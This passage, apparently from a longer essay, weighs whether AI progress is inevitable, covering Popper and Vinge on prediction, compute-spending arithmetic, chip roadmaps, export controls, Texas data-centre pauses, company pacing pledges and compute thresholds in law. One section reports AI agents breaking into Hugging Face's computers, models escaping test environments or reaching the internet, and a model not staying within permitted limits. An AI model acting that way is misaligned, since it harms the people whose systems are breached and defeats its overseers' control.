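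Electric factories show why this takes so long. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the flow of work. This often meant new buildings and new ways of managing workers. These changes took about four decades from the opening of the first power stations.

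Dangerous mistakes also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but when independent researchers tested it at a hospital, the program missed about two thirds of the cases. Hospitals have reason to be careful with the next such program, no matter how much computation went into it.

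This argument is mainly about when change will come, and slower change gives people time to influence its form and distribution. But electricity eventually reached nearly every factory, so a technology can spread slowly and still lead to a fixed outcome. The historical pattern may also be a poor guide to AI that can do much of the reorganising itself. An AI company can use a new system in its own research without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it, and Dafoe's mechanism implies that institutions that adapt too slowly will lose out to rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence about how organisations adopt tools, but less about what happens if AI can replace those organisations.

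### Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) offered a general proof that nobody can predict history, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its main steps are these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

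Few determinists would deny the opening premise, since technology is itself a kind of knowledge. Popper supports the other premise by observing that we cannot know today what we shall discover only tomorrow. To predict a new theory in full detail, a forecaster would have to think of it, and then it would no longer be a future discovery. Popper adds that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results, and that any attempt gets the answer only after the event. He thinks the same holds for a whole society of predictors.

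The proof rules out predicting the content of future knowledge, but not its amount. Moore could predict how fast the number of transistors on a chip would grow without knowing how engineers would fit them in. Kurzweil's price-performance curve is the same kind of prediction, so the proof does not refute it. A forecaster can also predict the spread of knowledge that someone already has. After OpenAI released GPT-4, it was reasonable to expect other companies to build something similar.

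Popper also argues against relying on trends. A scientific law holds wherever its conditions hold, but a trend describes a particular period and lasts only as long as its causes. His example was population growth, which he said might continue for centuries or even thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years after his book, von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated two thousand years of population growth to infinity, just before the growth rate peaked.

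Popper accepted that Step 3 follows only for those parts of history that new knowledge can affect. He did not object to conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a price control will do. Much of the case about whether and when a technology will arrive is therefore unaffected by his proof. The proof does more to weaken forecasts of the society that follows, because that society depends on inventions, laws and political ideas that people have yet to devise in response to the technology. Someone in 1850 might have guessed that industry would keep growing, but could not have described the welfare state without inventing most of it.

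### Vinge's limit to prediction

Vinge thought that passing the threshold would make the future unpredictable. A science-fiction writer can imagine characters about as intelligent as the writer, but has no reliable way to work out what much more intelligent beings would do. In a 1993 paper for a NASA conference, he described writers who felt an "opaque wall" across the future. He was still willing to predict when the threshold would be passed, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

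Vinge thought the Singularity was inevitable. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 he considered the exact technical route to it unpredictable but unimportant. By 1993 he had added that competition would drive countries to build the machines that would bring it about, because the advantage of having them is so great that if one country forbids them, another will build them first. He also discussed what might follow, including human extinction, but treated these outcomes as possible rather than inevitable.

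Vinge's position conflicts with any claim that a threshold in computing power indicates one specific future. If he is right, a forecaster who correctly dates the threshold has found the point at which detailed forecasts stop being reliable. Kurzweil cannot accept this and also predict that after 2045 people will merge with their machines and intelligence will spread through the universe. He has to argue that what follows the threshold is at least partly predictable.

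People can sometimes forecast what a technology will do in broad terms without predicting the details. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a much weaker player could safely predict that it would beat a beginner, because the rules define winning and engineers built the machine to win. Similarly, someone might predict that very capable machines will do most kinds of work more cheaply than people, without knowing how. Physical limits support other broad forecasts, such as that no machine will send signals faster than light or compute without using energy.

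The chess forecast works because everyone knows Deep Blue's goal. Forecasting a society requires knowing what the most capable machines or their owners will aim for, and neither can be inferred from a count of operations per second. Even with an ordinary technology, people can easily predict its development correctly and still be wrong about its social effects. In 1853 Karl Marx predicted that railways would bring modern industry to India and that this industry would dissolve the hereditary divisions of labour on which caste rested. India now has large industries and one of the world's largest railway networks, but caste still influences whom many Indians marry and how they vote.

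## What political and business decisions have done to the growth of computing

Kurzweil's main evidence that people cannot steer computing is that the price of computation kept falling through two world wars and the Great Depression. But the computation used to train AI has grown much faster than that price has fallen, mostly because companies chose to spend more on training.

### Spending, price and time

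The computation in a training run is the product of four quantities:

total FLOP = money spent on chips × peak FLOP/s per dollar × share of the peak achieved × length of the run in seconds.

For example, an Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) at peak and has sold for about $30,000, so a dollar buys about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A company that buys $1 billion worth of H100s and runs them at 40 percent of their peak for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) performs 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^10 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 FLOP, or about 1.1 × 10^26.

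Directors and investors decide how much to spend on computing. Engineers largely determine how much computing speed a dollar buys, but the seller's prices also affect it. Nvidia's gross margin has been about 75 percent, so its customers pay about four times what the chips cost to make. If Nvidia halved its prices, a dollar would buy twice the computing speed without any technical progress, at least until the chips ran out.

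Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar improves by roughly 30 percent a year. Together, these rates increase the computation used in the largest runs about 3.1-fold a year (2.4 × 1.3), with spending accounting for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Over ten years, computation would grow about 87,000-fold at these rates, compared with about 14-fold from cheaper chips alone if spending stayed flat.

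No company can raise spending at this rate for long. If the largest run cost $100 million in 2023 and the cost kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a single run would cost more than the world's yearly output by about 2039. Well before then, someone will have to decide to stop raising spending this fast.

Developers also choose how long to train, though competition limits the choice. Suppose a developer needs the best possible model by a fixed date and must settle on its chips and methods when the run starts. A longer run gives the chips more time, but it has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to L × e^(−gL), where L is the length of the run, which is greatest when L = 1/g. If chips improve 1.3-fold a year and methods threefold, g is ln 3.9, or about 1.36, and the best length is about nine months.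 If only the chips improve, the best length is almost four years.

### Moore's law as a shared target

The price of computation also depends partly on coordination between companies. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, masks and wafers, which come from different companies and take years to develop. Each supplier needs to know what pace the others expect, because it will lose customers if it moves too slowly, and if it moves too fast, the products its own must work with won't be ready.

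In 1992 the American semiconductor industry began publishing a common timetable, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade. The roadmap listed the feature sizes that chips should reach over the next fifteen years and marked in red the targets nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, so suppliers could see where to direct their research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has described trends like this shrinking of chip features as partly self-fulfilling, because companies invest on the assumption that the trends will continue.

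Firms tried to beat the dates in the industry's roadmap. The 1994 edition scheduled features of 180 nanometres for 2001, and the 1997 edition brought that date forward to 1999. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 percent of ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, partly to speed up work on extreme ultraviolet lithography. Chip factories began using it for mass production around 2019, years later than the industry had planned. The same three chipmakers had aimed to switch to larger wafers, 450 millimetres across, in 2012, but the industry abandoned the change because the equipment would have cost too much.

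The roadmap cannot have created Moore's law, which had already held for more than twenty-five years by 1992. Companies may have used Moore's forecast as an informal target before then, but there is no similar industry without a target to compare them with.

Physical limits got in the way of some of the roadmap's targets. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V its voltage and f its switching frequency. If engineers shrink it by a factor s, they can divide C and V by s and multiply f by s. Each transistor then uses 1/s² as much power, and since s² times as many fit in the same area, the chip gets no hotter. Around 2005 engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. Cutting the current through a switched-off transistor tenfold takes at least (kT/q) ln 10, or about 60 millivolts at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the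 temperature and q the charge of an electron. A transistor therefore leaks if its voltage is too low. With V fixed, the power per area rises by s² if the frequency keeps rising.

The 2001 roadmap projected chips running at more than 11 billion cycles a second by 2010. Chips sold that year ran at 3 to 4 billion, and speeds have risen only modestly since. Chipmakers instead put more processors on each chip, which happens to suit neural networks. The roadmap helped companies reach what was physically possible at about the same time, but it could not lower the voltage at which a transistor leaks.

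### Technologies that people held back

It is easier to judge whether people can also slow a technology by looking at cases where they knew how to use it and didn't, such as nuclear power. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in 1978, but voters then rejected it in a referendum by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, and it has never run. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023. In the United States, regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The two reactors they then approved at Vogtle in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and together cost more than $30 billion.

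Opposition was only one cause of the American pause in building reactors. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. France, which had access to the same technology, chose in 1974 to build reactors quickly and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. The American pause may be ending. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island that closed in 2019 and that its owner plans to restart.

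Human germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, is restricted more tightly. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy banned the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly allowed it. The only confirmed births are the twins and a third child from He's work, although American start-ups raised money in 2025 to study embryo editing.

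Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected more examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), and her colleague Jeffrey Heninger examined nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials in more detail. They use the term "resisted technological temptations" for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but did not.

| Technology | What stopped it | For how long | What happened next |
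|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments | Leading biologists asked colleagues to wait | About seven months, from July 1974 | Research resumed under safety rules agreed at a conference in California |
| Vaccines against group A strep | A US rule, after vaccinated children fell ill in a small trial | 1979 to 2005 | Research resumed, but there was still no licensed vaccine in 2025 |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | Ethical objections, as doctors had no reliable cure | About a year | Britain infected its first volunteers in March 2021, after approving vaccines tested in other ways |
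| A Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight with particles | Objections from environmental groups and the Saami people of northern Europe | From 2021 | Harvard ended the project in 2024 |

Those who think AI is inevitable object that the rewards in these cases were much smaller. The world spends very roughly $3.6 trillion a year on electricity (30 trillion kilowatt-hours at 12 cents each), so nuclear power that made it a quarter cheaper would save $0.9 trillion a year. Workers earn about half of the world's $110 trillion annual income, so machines that could do all their work could replace about $55 trillion a year in labor, roughly sixty times as much. Germline editing has a close substitute, since most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can screen embryos instead.

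This objection is strong, and military rivalry makes it stronger. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and most countries signed a treaty against them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme afterwards. Large AI training runs, however, are much easier to find than germline editing or a weapons laboratory. Germline editing can be done in a clinic, whereas a run of 10^26 FLOP takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by one company, and as much electricity as a town. The historical cases show that people can hold back a useful technology for decades, but none involved a technology that was both as rewarding and as easy to detect as AI.

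### Government controls on chips and data centres

The United States has already used that visibility to control chip sales. In October 2022 it barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed slower versions to fit the rules, and a year later the government restricted those too. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a still weaker chip made for China. In May it withdrew a wider rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, two days before companies had to comply, and in July it reversed its decision on the H20. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200.

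The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H200 about 989 trillion. The decision to allow H200 sales alone therefore raised the speed of the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China 6.7-fold. Chip designers improving speed by 30 percent a year would need about seven years to achieve the same gain. The effect on AI is less clear. Chinese developers have bought smuggled chips, used domestic ones and found more efficient methods, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of theirs. Amodei now supports three bills to tighten the export controls, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

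Texas has restricted data centres' access to electricity. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for any that would use 75 megawatts or more. That is enough power for roughly 54,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting With State Agency Audits* (2026) describes a second order, issued on 21 September, that halted environmental permits.

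The permit pause lasted eight weeks. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that regulators resumed work by 16 November and soon gave SpaceX an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. The pause on grid connections has lasted longer. As of 28 November, 117 days into that pause, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December.

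The pause has delayed less than the size of the queue suggests. In August the queue held more than 1,800 requests for over 474 gigawatts, about five times the most power Texas has ever used at once. ERCOT has put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top category, and the head of the state's utility commission expects that much of the remaining demand will never materialize.

Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. She takes office in January. A company with all the chips it wants may still have to wait for her and the legislature before it can use them.

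### Companies that slowed themselves down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among them. The signatories argued that society may need the option to slow down, and that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to do so alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability.

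OpenAI twice paused some of its training after its own systems escaped control. In July a large group of its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects that pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. In September another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Late in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits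 in internal tests.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could cause catastrophic damage. He thought calls in 2023 for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

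Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026) revealed the delay on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay did not follow a security incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require about 60 to 90 days. He argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

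In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of models lead to a dangerous level of capability, he reasons, the waits would add only 84 days in total. A legal wait would matter more. If each generation takes six months and multiplies a gain by 1.5, as in the earlier example of a feedback loop, the gain grows 2.25× a year. Adding 14 days to every generation cuts this to about 2.1×, and adding 90 days cuts it to about 1.7×, assuming researchers cannot do the same work with an older model while they wait.

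Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The company's stock-market listing documents had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. That is a good reason to believe that Anthropic delayed something, but not that it would accept a larger sacrifice. Anthropic also released new models in September and November.

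Other decisions favored growth. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. According to a count published by Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned early in the year for about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. No pause by an AI company in 2026 came close to offsetting that increase.

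### Whether any trend changed

These decisions have not visibly slowed AI. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

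But pauses this short would not show up in the data even if they worked perfectly. If the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, an 11-day halt makes the largest run on a given date about 4 percent smaller than it would have been, and a six-week halt makes it about 14 percent smaller. Companies now rarely publish how much computation they use, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Every leading developer would have to stop for about six and a half months to make a difference that large.

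Decisions also take time to have an effect. Companies ordered many of the chips they installed in 2026 a year or more earlier, and a data centre that misses its connection in Texas this autumn might not have trained a model until 2028. A pause in one activity can also free computers for another. Anthropic continued its small-scale research while it delayed pre-training its next model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Even if growth did slow in 2027, we would need to separate the effects of the pauses from those of shortages of power or money, and we can't observe how computing would have grown without the pauses.

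The lack of a visible change is therefore weak evidence that decisions don't matter. The growth in spending is better evidence that they do, because without it the largest training runs of 2026 would be thousands of times smaller.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have written amounts of computation into law for a different purpose from Kurzweil's. A legal threshold identifies which developers have extra duties.

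| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Notifying the European Commission, testing for and reducing major risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | In force for these models since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting training plans and safety tests to the government | President Biden signed it in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
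| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publishing safety information, reporting critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The thresholds reflect the models that existed when officials chose them. Training GPT-4, the most advanced model in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold covered it, while the American one covered only its successors. Meta's Llama 3.1 also falls between the two thresholds. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1, with 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and about 1.56 × 10^13 tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold and less than half of the American one.

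A model above the European threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new law. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. Trump revoked the American executive order less than fifteen months after it was issued, with no immediate effect on the amount of computing being done.

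Supporters value computing thresholds mainly for their convenience. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training computation is easy to measure, hard to reduce without making the model worse, and known before training begins, so a regulator can act before a dangerous model exists. A developer can tell whether a law applies using only the six-FLOP rule. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, because 10^26 FLOP costs well over $100 million at ordinary rental prices. Heim and Koessler recommend using computation as a first filter, followed by closer tests to decide which models are dangerous.

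Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who studies how AI models scale, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better methods and more computation per answer can make a model highly capable without pushing it over the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill in 2024 partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold as the vetoed bill but lighter duties.

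A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run would cover a much steadier number, about 15 new models a year. But under a relative threshold, a developer could not be sure which rules applied to it until its rivals revealed how much computation they had used.

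Some companies would prefer thresholds based on what models can do. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards. He has also suggested limits on the computers used for training, but thinks they may be easier to get around than tests of behaviour, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor their models better. If a model gives each correct token a typical probability p, its log-perplexity is −ln p, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which OpenAI measured on its own private code. If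 these are natural logarithms, the typical probability rose from 37 to 40 percent. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47 percent, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

This is a new version of the claim that a number shows which abilities will arrive, but perplexity has an advantage over a count of operations. It measures the trained model, so better methods lower it just as more computation does. Pachocki himself lists several of the older weaknesses that remain. Companies use different test data, nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and writing out intermediate steps makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* therefore recommends using perplexity alongside other tests, and leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed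 human intelligence.
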